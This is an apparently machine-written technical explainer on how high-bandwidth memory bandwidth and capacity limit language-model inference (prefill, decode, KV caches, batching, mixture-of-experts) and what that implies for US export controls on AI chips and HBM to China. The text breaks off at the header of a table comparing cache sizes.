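# Memory bandwidth and high-bandwidth memory export controls as limits on AI inference capacity

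## What an AI chip does when it serves a language model

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is computer memory made of several silicon dies stacked on top of one another and placed right beside a processor. Every major maker of AI chips uses it, and in December 2024 the United States restricted its export to China. How much that restriction can achieve depends partly on what the memory does during inference, or serving, which means running a trained model to answer requests.

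A large language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words. It consists mostly of weights, the billions of numbers that its developer set during training. At the common precision of 16 bits, each weight takes up two bytes. The 70-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3 therefore needs 140 GB of memory just to store its weights, and OpenAI's older GPT-3 needs 350 GB, according to figures collected by Patel and Singh (2026) in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*.

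### One request, step by step

Suppose that a user pastes in a letter of 1,500 tokens and asks Llama 3 for a summary, which comes to 300 tokens.

Operators keep the weights permanently in HBM so that the processor can fetch them without delay when a request arrives, as Patel, Xie and Bennett (2025) explain in *Scaling the Memory Wall*, a study of the HBM industry. One Nvidia H100, a widely used data-centre chip, has 80 GB of memory, so at least two are needed to hold the 140 GB of weights.

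The work then begins with prefill, in which the chips process all 1,500 tokens of the letter at once. The model is a series of layers, and in each layer an operation called attention lets every token draw on the tokens before it. For each token the layer computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with the keys of the earlier tokens, and uses the strength of each match to decide how much of each earlier value to mix in. In symbols:

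Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Here Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values arranged as tables with one row per token, d is the length of a key, and softmax turns the match scores into shares that add up to one. By the end of prefill, the chips have produced the first token of the summary and stored every key and value they computed in the KV cache. *PackInfer* (2026), a paper on faster attention, distinguishes prefill, which determines how long the user waits for the first token, from the next stage, which determines the time between tokens.

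The next stage, decode, takes a separate step for each remaining token, because the model cannot choose a token until it has the one before it. In every step the chips read the weights from HBM, read the whole KV cache so that attention can compare the new token with everything before it, do the arithmetic, and append one new key and value per layer to the cache. For the 300-token summary, the chips read the full set of weights once in prefill and 299 more times in decode. During decode the cache grows from 1,500 entries to about 1,800.

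Without the cache, each step would have to recompute the keys and values of the letter and the summary so far. *HyPAIC* (2026), which presents a design for a personal AI computer, reports that the cache greatly reduces the computation decode needs but is also the main reason memory limits decode. Memory must hold the cache and deliver all of it again for every token.

In practice, a server normally processes a batch of many users' requests together. The requests share one copy of the weights, but each needs its own KV cache. Many recent models use a "mixture of experts" design, which splits much of the network into blocks called experts and sends each token through only a few of them. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, has 256 experts. Each token therefore needs only part of the weights, but memory still has to hold them all. Reasoning models generate many intermediate "thought" tokens before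 the answer the user sees, which lengthens decode and enlarges the cache.

Prefill and decode make different demands on the hardware. In *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026), Ma and Patterson, two engineers at Google, liken prefill to training because it handles many tokens in parallel and is often limited by arithmetic. Decode is sequential and usually limited by memory. *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (2026), a survey of ways to manage the KV cache, adds that decode needs both fast reading of the cache and enough space to keep it close to the processor. Because the two stages have different needs, operators of large services often run them on separate servers.

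### The parts of the chip

The H100 is a graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip that does many simple calculations in parallel. "Chip" is used loosely here for the finished package, which contains several dies, each a single piece of silicon.

The logic die does the arithmetic. In the H100 it measures 814 square millimetres and holds 80 billion transistors, according to a technical description by Nvidia (2022). Its 528 tensor cores are circuits for multiplying matrices, which makes up most of a language model's work. The die also carries a 50 MB cache of fast memory, but Llama 3's weights would fill that 2,800 times over, so the chip has to fetch them from outside the die. Designers cannot make the die much bigger. In a 2026 comparison of Huawei's and Nvidia's chips, the research group Epoch AI puts the practical maximum for one logic die at about 850 square millimetres. Nvidia's newer Blackwell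 chips get past this limit by joining two large dies in one package.

Five stacks of HBM sit beside the logic die. Each stack has layers of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, on top of a base die that manages traffic with the processor. In 2025, stacks usually had eight or twelve DRAM layers. Vertical wires through the silicon, called through-silicon vias (TSVs), carry power and data up and down the stack. To build a stack, a memory company etches holes through the dies, fills them with metal, grinds the silicon thin, adds tiny solder bumps and bonds the layers together. In *HBM*, Applied Materials counts about 19 steps on top of the roughly 700 that conventional DRAM requires; the company sells equipment for most of them.

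The nineteen extra steps are hard ones. The vias take up room, so one of SK Hynix's ordinary DDR4 dies stores 85 percent more bits per square millimetre than its HBM3 does. Losses also compound as stacks get taller. If each bond succeeds 99 percent of the time, about 92 percent of eight-layer stacks will work, but only about 89 percent of twelve-layer stacks. Patel and colleagues, who use this kind of calculation, warn that it overstates the yield of tall stacks, because small flaws that are harmless in a few layers can add up to a fatal one.

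A stack of HBM3 can transfer data sixteen times as fast as a module of DDR5, the standard memory for servers, because it has sixteen times as many data connections. The stack has 1,024 connections, each carrying up to 6.4 gigabits per second, for a total of 819 GB per second. The DDR5 module can run each connection at the same speed but has only 64 for data, so it delivers 51 GB per second.

An ordinary circuit board cannot carry wires packed so densely. The logic die and the HBM stacks therefore sit together on an interposer, usually a thin slab of silicon with fine copper wiring, which connects them over very short distances. The stacks must sit right at the edge of the logic die, and they can use only two of its four edges because the other two carry connections out of the package. This leaves little room for more stacks, so designers add capacity by making each stack taller.

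Successive generations of HBM have raised both the speed and the size of a stack. Ma and Patterson give these maximum values:

| Generation | Year introduced | Bandwidth per stack (GB/s) | Capacity per stack (GB) | Nvidia chip that uses it | Stacks on that chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM2 | 2016 | 307 | 8 | V100 | 4 |
| HBM2E | 2019 | 461 | 24 | A100 | 5 |
| HBM3 | 2022 | 819 | 24 | H100 | 5 |
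| HBM3E | 2023 | 1,254 | 48 | B100 | 8 |
| HBM4 | 2026 | 2,048 | 64 | R100 | 8 |

Shipped products often fall short of these ceilings. The H100's five stacks supply about 670 GB per second and 16 GB each.

HBM manufacturing is also a separate industry from logic chip manufacturing. *High-Bandwidth Memory* (AI Frontiers, 2026), a commentary on US export policy, reports that three companies control 97 percent of HBM wafer production: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. It also reports that HBM accounts for half the production cost of an AI chip.

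### Arithmetic speed, bandwidth and capacity

Three numbers describe most of what an AI chip can do for a language model, and it is easy to conflate them as "power".

Arithmetic speed is the number of calculations a chip can do per second. Nvidia's specification sheet lists 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second for the SXM, the main version of the H100. That figure assumes that two of every four weights in the model are zero, so the chip can skip them. The speed for ordinary "dense" arithmetic is half that, about 989 trillion.

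Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second that the chip can move between its memory and its arithmetic units. For the H100 it is 3.35 terabytes per second.

Memory capacity is the number of bytes the memory can hold, which is 80 GB for the H100. At full bandwidth, the chip needs about 24 milliseconds to read all of it once. In that time, its tensor cores could perform about 24 trillion operations.

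AI Frontiers compares the chip to a factory in which HBM is both the stockroom and the conveyor belt. Capacity is the size of the stockroom, bandwidth is the speed of the belt, and arithmetic speed is how fast the workers assemble the parts they receive. Fast workers don't help much if the belt is slow. For the request described above, arithmetic speed matters most while the chips process the letter, and bandwidth matters most while they generate the summary. Capacity determines how many chips are needed to hold the model and how much room remains for other users' KV caches.

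A chip's arithmetic speed, memory bandwidth and memory capacity do not rise and fall together. Nvidia's H100 NVL has 16 percent less arithmetic speed than the H100 SXM, but 16 percent more bandwidth and 94 GB of memory. Huawei scheduled its Ascend 950DT for the last quarter of 2026. By Epoch AI's figures, it has roughly half the 8-bit arithmetic speed of the H100 SXM, a chip from 2022. But it has 4 terabytes per second of bandwidth, about a fifth more than the SXM, and 144 GB of memory, 80 percent more. Whether the Ascend is worse for serving a model depends on which of the three limits the work.

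### Why governments care about serving capacity

A model's weights are a file. Anyone who has trained the model, downloaded its published weights or stolen them can copy that file at almost no cost, but running the model requires chips. Two H100s can serve the 70-billion-weight Llama 3 to a small number of people. A government would need far more chips to offer it to a hundred million citizens, or to run a hundred thousand copies at once as agents that write software or look for security flaws. Deployment capacity is the number of tokens or simultaneous users that a stock of chips can serve at an acceptable speed. Hardware controls do little against a group that needs to run only one copy of a model, but they can affect how many copies a large company or a state can run.

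This capacity also matters commercially because the cost of inference determines whether a model pays for itself, as Ma and Patterson point out. It affects the development of new models too. In reinforcement learning, a training method, a model produces many attempts and learns from the ones that score well. Much of the computing goes into generating those attempts, which is inference, so a shortage of chips for serving can slow development as well as use. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) attributes the US focus on chips partly to concerns that chips with AI applications could help malicious actors and strengthen the militaries of US adversaries.

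The main US instrument is the export licence, a government document that permits a specific export transaction. About 95 percent of the items exported from the United States need no licence, according to the International Trade Administration's *U.S. Export Licenses*. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, is responsible for most of the commercial goods that do need one, including advanced chips. It writes the rules, decides on applications and investigates violations. Its authority also covers re-exports, in which a buyer abroad passes a controlled item on to another country.

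A licence requirement can amount to a ban or be much milder, depending on how BIS reviews applications. Under a "presumption of denial", BIS refuses a licence unless the exporter can show good reason for an exception, while under case-by-case review it may decide either way. In January 2026 BIS moved certain AI chips bound for China from presumption of denial to case-by-case review with strict conditions, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis in *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026).

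BIS can apply such a requirement to different parts of the hardware. Arithmetic speed comes from the logic die, while bandwidth and capacity come mainly from the HBM. Different factories make the die and the HBM, and a later packaging step joins them, so the United States can restrict memory as a component, separately from finished chips. If the purpose is to limit how much AI a country can deploy, the question is whether restricting arithmetic speed, memory bandwidth or memory capacity would be most effective.

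## Why generating text is usually limited by memory bandwidth

Either arithmetic speed or memory bandwidth can limit a chip, depending on how much calculation it does with each byte it fetches. Each time the chip reads a weight, it can use it for every token of the prompt during prefill, but for only one token during decode for a single user.

### The roofline model

Arithmetic intensity is the number of arithmetic operations a chip performs per byte it moves from memory. The roofline model, which Williams and colleagues published in 2009, uses this number to put a ceiling on the speed of any piece of work. Bi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RooflineBench*, apply it to language models on small devices in this form:

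attainable speed = min(peak arithmetic speed, memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

On a graph, the ceiling rises in a straight line with intensity until it reaches the chip's peak arithmetic speed, then stays flat. The two parts meet at the ridge point, where intensity equals peak arithmetic speed divided by bandwidth. For the H100 SXM, 989 trillion operations per second divided by 3.35 trillion bytes per second gives about 295 operations per byte. Work below that intensity is memory-bound, so faster arithmetic units would not speed it up, while work above it is compute-bound and would not benefit from faster memory.

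Decode for one user has an arithmetic intensity far below the ridge point. To produce a token, the chip multiplies each weight by a number and adds the result to a running total, two operations per weight. At two bytes per weight, the intensity is about one operation per byte, as Bi and colleagues derive. At that intensity, an H100 can perform at most 3.35 trillion operations per second, a third of one percent of its peak.

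The gap between arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth has widened over time. Ma and Patterson report that the 64-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold.

### A worked example

An operator can run the 70-billion-weight Llama 3 on a server with eight H100s, splitting every layer across the chips so that they read their shares of the 140 GB of weights at the same time. Together the chips read 26.8 TB per second, so one pass through the weights takes 5.2 milliseconds. The arithmetic for one user's token requires 140 billion operations, which take 0.018 milliseconds at the chips' combined speed of about 7,900 trillion operations per second. The arithmetic units are therefore idle for more than 99 percent of the step.

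Batching gives them something to do, because the chips can apply each weight to every user's token while they have it at hand. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, writes the time for one decode step as

step time = max(pN / B, 2Nb / C)

where N is the number of weights, p the bytes per weight, b the batch size, B the bandwidth and C the arithmetic speed. The left-hand term is the time to read the weights and the right-hand term the time to do the arithmetic. The formula takes the larger of the two, not their sum, because a chip can fetch the next weights while it is still calculating with the last ones. The terms are equal when

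b\* = pC / 2B

The size of the model cancels out of b\*, and so does the number of chips, because using eight chips multiplies both B and C by eight. For H100s and 16-bit weights, b\* is 295. This matches the ridge point because each user in the batch adds one operation per byte.

| Batch size | Reading weights (ms) | Arithmetic (ms) | Tokens per second, each user | Tokens per second, all users |
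|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.2 | 0.02 | 191 | 191 |
| 32 | 5.2 | 0.6 | 191 | 6,100 |
| 295 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 191 | 56,500 |
| 590 | 5.2 | 10.4 | 96 | 56,500 |

These idealized figures exclude KV caches and communication between chips. The server can handle up to 295 users at once without slowing anyone's text. Adding more users slows text generation for everyone without increasing the server's total output, so Erdil advises sending further requests to another group of chips.

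By the same calculation, a restriction that halved the server's memory bandwidth would halve its output with 32 users, while one that halved its arithmetic speed would have no effect. With 590 users, these effects would be reversed.

Prefill behaves like a very large batch because the chips can apply each weight to all the prompt's tokens at once. For the 1,500-token letter in the earlier example, the arithmetic takes about 27 milliseconds and reading the weights once takes 5.2 milliseconds. If no one else is using the server, the 299 decode steps that follow take 1.6 seconds. The server therefore spends nearly 60 times as long writing the summary as processing the letter, although the letter is five times as long.

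*FengHuang* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft Research proposal for a new memory system, reports that decode moves roughly 100 times as many bytes per operation as prefill for Qwen3, a Chinese model. The exact ratio depends on prompt length and batch size, but the ridge point of an H100 is well above one operation per byte and well below the 1,500 or so for the letter.

### Why batching does not help with the KV cache

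The chips must read each user's KV cache as well as the model's weights, so an operator can't always escape the bandwidth limit by filling a batch of 295, as it could if the chips read only weights. Each cache is useful for only one user, so adding a second user doubles both the cache reads and the arithmetic that goes with them. The intensity of that part of the work therefore doesn't change.

By Patel and Singh's figures, the Llama 3 70B cache for a user with 4,096 tokens of context takes up 1.3 GB. The caches of 295 such users come to almost 400 GB, nearly three times the size of the weights. The eight H100s take 20 milliseconds to read the weights and caches together, compared with 5.2 milliseconds for the weights alone. Each user therefore gets 50 tokens per second, and the server's total falls from 56,500 tokens per second to about 14,750.

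A bigger batch would not restore the balance between reading and arithmetic. Each additional user with 4,096 tokens adds 0.05 milliseconds of reading and only 0.02 milliseconds of arithmetic, so the gap widens as the batch grows. For this model on these chips, the two times added per user are equal at a context of about 1,500 tokens, roughly the length of the letter. If the average user has more context than that, no batch size makes decode compute-bound.

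Recasens, Agullo and colleagues (2026), in *SLIM*, measured the effect inside the chip. They ran two small models, Mistral-7B and Granite-8B, on an H100 while varying the number of users, the length of the prompts and the length of the answers, and used Nvidia's profiling tools to record what the hardware was doing. For the attention operation in Mistral-7B they found:

| Users in the batch | Operations per byte | Trillion operations per second | Share of memory bandwidth in use |
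|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.95 | 1.8 | 28% |
| 34 | 3.87 | 4.3 | 68% |
| 258 | 3.96 | 5.9 | 92% |

Increasing the number of users 64-fold left the intensity unchanged. It stays near four operations per byte because Mistral-7B lets four queries share each key and value, so each two-byte number in the cache is used in four multiplications and four additions. Like more users, longer prompts and answers filled up the bandwidth without raising the intensity. Over the whole of decode, including the work on weights, the tensor cores were active less than 30 percent of the time on average, while the memory ran at close to 80 percent of its bandwidth.

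Output therefore reached a plateau. Beyond about 64 users, attention took up more of each step than the work on weights did, and adding users increased output little. *Mind the Memory Gap* (2025) had already reported such a plateau for every model it tested at its largest batch size. The 2026 study used an unusual version of the H100 with 1.62 TB per second of bandwidth, about half that of the SXM, so a standard chip would reach the plateau later. The intensity of four would be the same on any chip and is far below the ridge point of both versions.

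### Mixture-of-experts models spread a batch thinly

Mixture-of-experts models also make batching less effective. DeepSeek-V3 sends each token to 8 of its 256 experts, so in a batch of 295 tokens, the average expert receives about nine. The chips then use each of that expert's weights about nine times per read instead of 295. For the average expert to receive 295 tokens, the batch would have to contain about 9,400. *Opportunistic Expert Activation* (2025) also puts the required batch size in the thousands.

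With one user, the chips read only the eight experts that the token needs, which is a large saving. The saving disappears as users join, because their tokens go to different experts. Park, Jeun and colleagues (2026), in *SlimWise*, give the expected number of distinct experts in a batch, if routing is random and even, as

distinct experts = m × [1 − (1 − k/m)^b]

where m is the number of experts, k the number each token uses and b the batch size. With 256 experts and 8 per token, a batch of 32 needs about 163 of them and a batch of 64 about 222, or 87 percent. Real routing is uneven, and popular experts attract more than their share. Park and colleagues measured Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has the same 256 experts and 8 per token, and found that a batch of 64 read about 75 percent of the 60 GiB of expert weights in each step. At the largest batch they tried, the chips read nearly all of them,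 yet the average expert still received fewer than ten tokens.

They then, in effect, tested the bandwidth explanation directly. They barred the model from using some of its experts but kept the number per token at eight, which reduces the bytes the chips read in decode without changing the arithmetic per token. Decode sped up by as much as 1.5 times, while prefill stayed within a few percent of its original speed. If arithmetic had been the limit in decode, removing experts should not have sped it up either.

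The problem has grown as designers have moved to more and smaller experts. *Sieve* (2026) sorts experts by the number of tokens they receive and treats those with more than about four as typically compute-bound, a far lower threshold than 295. By that standard, the older model Mixtral has almost no memory-bound experts at batch sizes of 64 or more, while newer models have a notable share even in large batches.

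Large operators can reduce this effect by pooling requests. They spread the experts over many chips, so that each chip holds only a few experts and processes the tokens meant for them from all users across the chips. In an example in *LatentMoE* (2026), each GPU holds two experts, but the experts are still memory-bound at the batch sizes that suit fast, interactive use. Pooling also adds time, because chips must exchange tokens in every layer.

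### How fast decode could go

Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLM Inference*, put these pieces together in a limit study, a calculation of the best speed that given hardware could reach if software wasted nothing. The four researchers, all at Nvidia, call their model LIMINAL. It computes the time for a decode step as

step time = max(arithmetic time, memory time) + exposed delay

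Memory time is the total size of the weights and all users' KV caches, divided by the combined bandwidth of the chips. Exposed delay is mostly time chips spend waiting for one another. When several chips share a layer, each produces a partial result, and they must combine these results before any can continue. The study assumes three such exchanges per layer, each taking 0.2 microseconds in small groups of chips and 1.5 microseconds in groups of more than 16.

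The researchers applied the model to Llama 3 70B, Llama 3 405B and DeepSeek-V3, with contexts from 1,000 to 128,000 tokens. Their baseline chip resembles one die of Nvidia's Blackwell, with 4 TB per second of bandwidth and 2,250 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which puts its ridge point at about 560. They assumed 8-bit weights, so one user's decode starts at about two operations per byte instead of one. These are the intensities they calculated:

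| Model | 1 user, 4K context | 32 users, 4K context | 32 users, 128K context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 2.1 | 51.6 | 20.3 |
| Llama 3 405B | 2.1 | 61.0 | 40.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.4 | 10.1 | 89.8 |

No value in the table comes near 560. The study finds that decoding small batches uses one percent or less of the chip's tensor arithmetic capacity. The Llama models' arithmetic intensity falls as contexts lengthen and the caches take up more memory than the weights. DeepSeek-V3's intensity starts low because 32 users are too few to fill its experts, then rises because of its unusual form of attention. Its figures are also a little too low at small batches, since LIMINAL assumes that the chips read every expert in every step.

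More bandwidth raises speed, up to a point. With 8 baseline chips, a single user of Llama 3 405B could get 86 tokens per second at a context of 4,000 tokens. With 128 chips, which have 16 times the bandwidth, the user could get 776, or nine times as many. Most of the shortfall comes from communication. The model has 126 layers, and three exchanges per layer at 1.5 microseconds each add up to 0.57 milliseconds, more than two-fifths of the time for each token. When the researchers cut the delay per exchange to 0.2 microseconds and varied only the bandwidth, doubling or quadrupling it increased speed greatly, but further increases helped less and less.

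Real hardware can fall well short of these limits. Davies and colleagues timed one matrix multiplication from Llama 3 405B on an H100, and it took 736 microseconds when it should have taken 146. They attribute much of the gap to software. They also compared LIMINAL with a detailed simulation of a commercial chip they do not name, and LIMINAL's limits were between 1.6 and 2.3 times the simulated speeds for whole models. LIMINAL is therefore useful for identifying which resource matters, but it is a poor forecast of tokens per second.

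### Measured speed against the bandwidth limit

Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, tested the simplest prediction of the theory, which is that the time per token for a single user should equal the bytes of weights and cache divided by the chip's bandwidth. The study ran three models of 7 to 8 billion weights on four Nvidia GPUs at contexts between 2,048 and 16,384 tokens. For Qwen-2.5-7B at the shortest context, the results were:

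| GPU | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Speed as a share of the bandwidth limit |
|---|---|---|
| L4 | 300 | 81% |
| L40S | 864 | 72% |
| A100 | 2,039 | 31% |
| H100 | 3,350 | 27% |

The prediction is nearly right for the slow L4 but wrong by a factor of almost four for the H100, which has 11 times the L4's bandwidth but produced text only a little over four times as fast. The RTX 3090, an older consumer card with 936 GB per second of bandwidth, fits the pattern. It reached about 63 percent of its limit in a side measurement in *LLMs or Naive Bayes?* (2026).

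Chen's explanation is launch overhead. A decode step consists of hundreds of small programs that the server's ordinary processor starts one after another on the GPU. Starting each one takes about as long on any GPU, so the delay matters much more on a chip that reads its memory quickly than on a slower one. Chen tested this with CUDA Graphs, an Nvidia feature that records the whole sequence once and then replays it with a single command. Chen predicted in advance that the speed-up would be more than 1.15 times on the H100 and less than that on the L4. The measured speed-up was 1.26 times on the H100, averaged over ten sessions, and 1.03 times on the L4.

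Launch overhead accounts for only part of the gap in this test. Even with CUDA Graphs, the H100 reached only about 38 percent of its bandwidth limit. Something else must take up most of the remaining time, but the experiment did not identify it.

Counting bytes also gives inaccurate estimates of step time for mixture-of-experts models. *Why Speculative Decoding Works Better Than Predicted on Sparse MoE Models* (2026) studies speculative decoding, in which a model checks several guessed tokens in one step. The guesses go to different experts, so the step reads more weights, but it took less extra time than the byte count predicted. The error was small for Mixtral, which has large experts, and much bigger for Qwen3-235B, which has small ones.

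These results are for one user at a time, so they are more relevant to a robot or a car than to a data centre. Chen also ran four users at once on the H100, with CUDA Graphs on. Each step took 1.25 times as long as with one user but produced four tokens instead of one, so output per second was 3.2 times as high. Batching spreads both the launch overhead and the reading of the weights over more users. In the large batches that Recasens and colleagues measured, the memory ran at close to its full bandwidth, so the shortfall for single users is weak evidence about whether bandwidth limits a busy server.

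### When arithmetic or communication sets the pace

Prefill is the most important exception, and batching increases its share of the server's time. Users in a batch share the time spent on decode, but a single long prompt already keeps the arithmetic units fully occupied, so batching does not reduce the prefill time per user. If 64 users each submit a 1,500-token letter to the eight H100s and ask for a 300-token summary, then in the ideal case each user's prefill occupies the server for 27 milliseconds, and each user's share of decode is about 30 milliseconds. A service that mostly reads long documents and returns short answers could spend most of its time on arithmetic.

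Few large services seem to look like that. Davies and colleagues report that DeepSeek assigned ten times as many servers to decode as to prefill for its V3 model. Recasens and colleagues found that decode took most of the time in every configuration they measured. Answers of 2,048 tokens lengthened the run to 26 seconds, while longer prompts added less than two seconds. Reasoning models shift the balance further towards decode. Prefill may also be becoming more memory-bound, since Li and colleagues find this shift in sparser models, which use a smaller share of their weights per token.

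Decode can also become compute-bound if the batch is large and the contexts are short. LIMINAL found this for DeepSeek-V3 on all three of the DRAM-based chip designs it examined. Part of the reason is the model's multi-head latent attention, which compresses each token's keys and values into one short list of numbers that all 128 attention heads share. The chips therefore read far fewer bytes and do more arithmetic with each. Davies and colleagues calculate that the intensity of this form of attention approaches 512 operations per byte at long contexts, compared with 32 for Llama 3 405B. Erdil concludes that models with latent attention tend to be compute-bound at long contexts, where other models are most firmly memory-bound. On LIMINAL's baseline chip, which has a ridge point of about 560, they would be just short of compute-bound. Either way, latent attention, which comes from a Chinese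 developer, is a large exception to the rule about KV caches.

Text generators that do not generate tokens one at a time avoid the memory bandwidth limit. Ma and Patterson point out that diffusion models, which draft all the tokens together and then refine them, need more arithmetic but no more memory.

The main alternative to memory bandwidth as an explanation for slow decode is communication between chips, which Erdil argues is the bigger constraint at scale. An operator who wants faster text can spread the model over more chips, so that each reads its share of the weights sooner, but the chips then spend longer combining their results. Eventually the added communication time cancels the time saved on reading. For Llama 3 70B on H100s, Erdil's simple model gives a top speed of 234 tokens per second, reached with 26 chips. At that speed, each step includes about 1.6 milliseconds of reading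 and 2.6 milliseconds of communication. Doubling every chip's memory bandwidth would raise the top speed by only about a quarter, while halving the communication delay would raise it by more than half.

However, Erdil is asking how fast one user's text can appear when the operator can add as many chips as it likes. Deployment capacity is the number of users a country can serve at a tolerable speed with a fixed stock of chips, and a country with that constraint would not spread a model over 26 chips to save a millisecond. On eight chips, by Erdil's formula, communication adds about 1.2 milliseconds to the 5.2 milliseconds of reading, so reading still takes most of the step.

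Communication between chips also makes large batches less attractive. The chips read the weights once regardless of the number of users, but the amount of data they exchange grows with each user. Erdil therefore finds that operators who want fast responses often do best with batches well below b\*, where memory bandwidth again limits how many tokens the chips produce.

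## How memory capacity limits the number of users served at once

An operator can add a user to a batch only if the chips have room for that user's KV cache. Memory capacity therefore limits the batch size, no matter how fast the chips read memory or compute. A dozen or so long conversations can fill a server that could hold hundreds of short ones.

### The size of a cache

For most models, anyone can work out the size of the cache from the published configuration. Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, gives the usual formula:

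cache per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number

The factor of 2 is needed because the model stores both a key and a value. Each layer runs several copies of attention, called heads, in parallel. The number of key-value heads is how many separate sets of keys and values a layer stores, and the head dimension is the length of each key or value.

Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head dimension of 128. At 16 bits per number, the keys and values for each token take up 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, or about 328 kB. A conversation of 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, needs about 33 GB.

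Eight H100s have 640 GB of memory. The weights take up 140 GB, leaving 500 GB, enough for 15 such conversations. Nvidia's H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but 141 GB of memory instead of 80. Eight H200s have 1,128 GB, leaving 988 GB after the weights, enough for 30. A rule based only on arithmetic speed would treat the two servers the same.

Real servers hold somewhat fewer conversations because the software also needs working space. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) tested Qwen3-14B, a smaller Chinese model, on one H100, with 85 percent of the memory available for weights and cache. The serving software reported room for 245,088 tokens, enough for 119 users with 2,048 tokens each but only 7 with 32,768. If the eight-chip servers also reserved 15 percent of their memory, they would hold 12 and 24 of the 100,000-token conversations instead of 15 and 30.

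### What extra memory buys

The H200 also has more bandwidth than the H100, 4.8 terabytes per second instead of 3.35. With their memories full of 100,000-token conversations, the two servers would ideally perform as follows:

| | Eight H100s | Eight H200s |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 15 | 30 |
| Time to read weights and caches | 23.6 ms | 29.2 ms |
| Tokens per second, each user | 42 | 34 |
| Tokens per second, all users | 640 | 1,030 |
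| Share of the time the arithmetic takes | 3% | 5% |

The H200s serve twice as many users and produce about 60 percent more text, mostly because of their higher bandwidth. With the H100s' bandwidth, they could still hold 30 conversations but would produce only 12 percent more text than the H100s, because they would have to read twice as much cache in each step. For a model like Llama 3 at this conversation length, capacity mainly determines how many users the server can hold, while total output depends mainly on bandwidth.

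Capacity has a much larger effect on total output when the weights fill most of the memory. If the chips read everything they hold in each step, a full server's output is

tokens per second = (B / s) × (1 − W / M)

where B is the bandwidth, s the size of one user's cache, W the size of the weights and M the memory capacity. The second factor is the share of memory left for caches. It is already 78 percent for Llama 3 on eight H100s, so more memory cannot raise it much.

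In one case from the limit study by Davies and colleagues, the model's weights initially leave little memory for caches. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights, which take up 671 GB at 8 bits each and nearly fill eight of the study's 96 GB chips. With contexts of 128,000 tokens, eight chips could produce at most 1,400 tokens per second, while 32 chips could produce at most 24,000, or 17 times as many. The added bandwidth accounts for a factor of four, and the larger share of memory available for caches accounts for roughly another four.

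Small batches leave arithmetic units idle, and chip design has made this worse. Li and colleagues calculate that arithmetic speed per gigabyte of memory rose about 34-fold between Nvidia's V100 and GB200. From GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, the arithmetic that models need per token fell about tenfold relative to their size in memory. An operator who needs more memory for caches generally has to buy more chips, including arithmetic units that the operator may not need.

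### How designers have shrunk the cache

In the original form of attention, every head has its own keys and values. With this design, Llama 3 70B, which has 64 heads, would need 2.6 MB of cache per token. Its developers instead used grouped-query attention, in which each group of eight heads shares one set of keys and values. Each head still has its own queries, but each layer stores only eight sets of keys and values instead of 64. This reduces the cache for a 128,000-token conversation from 336 GB to about 42 GB, according to the figures in *Predictive Multi-Tier Memory Management for KV Cache in Large-Scale GPU Inference* (2026). The older Llama 2 13B doesn't share keys and values between heads, and its cache per token is two and a half times as large as Llama 3 70B's.

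DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention shrinks the cache further. For each token, a layer caches only a compressed list of 512 numbers, shared by all its heads, and another 64 numbers that encode the token's position. DeepSeek-V3 has 61 layers, so at 16 bits (2 bytes) per number, the cache takes 61 × 576 × 2 = 70,272 bytes per token.

*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) compares DeepSeek-V3's cache with those of two models that use grouped-query attention. The Chinese model Qwen-2.5 72B needs 327,680 bytes per token, the same as Llama 3 70B, and Llama 3.1 405B needs 516,096. DeepSeek-V3 has the smallest cache of the three, even though it has by far the most weights. Davies and colleagues calculate that serving 32 users with 128,000 tokens each at 8-bit precision takes 1.4 TB of memory for Llama 3.1 405B and 762 GB for DeepSeek-V3.

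By September 2026 DeepSeek had reduced the cache much more. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes an open-weight model with 552 billion weights in its main network and a cache of 890 bytes per token. The usual formula does not apply to this model, but its configuration is public, so the sum can still be done by hand:

- Two of the 40 layers look only at the last 128 tokens, so their caches do not grow with the conversation. The other 38 also keep short caches of this kind, which come to a few megabytes in all.
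- The next 18 layers form three groups of six, and each group shares one long-range cache. These caches merge every two tokens into one entry, so the three groups store 1.5 entries per token.
- The last 20 layers all share a single cache with one entry per token.
- Each entry has 512 numbers, which take up 288 bytes at 4 bits each, including scaling factors. A 68-byte index key, which the model uses to find relevant entries, brings the total to 356 bytes.

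At 2.5 entries per token and 356 bytes per entry, the cache takes 890 bytes per token. A 100,000-token conversation therefore needs 89 MB, less than 1/300 of what Llama 3 70B needs. Storing numbers in fewer bits accounts for only part of this reduction, since at 16 bits per number the cache would still take only about 3.2 kB per token.

DeepSeek reports that the model performs better overall than its predecessor, V4-Flash, which has a cache about four times as large. But V4-Flash has only 284 billion weights and was trained on different data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the smaller cache on quality.

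Other large models of 2026 have much larger caches. The configuration of GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, appears in *FlashOffloading* (2026). It has 78 layers with latent attention, and 21 of them also store an index key of 128 numbers. At 16 bits, that comes to (78 × 576 + 21 × 128) × 2 = 95,232 bytes per token. These are the results for conversations of 100,000 tokens:

| Model | Cache per token (bytes) | Cache per conversation | Conversations in 500 GB of free memory |
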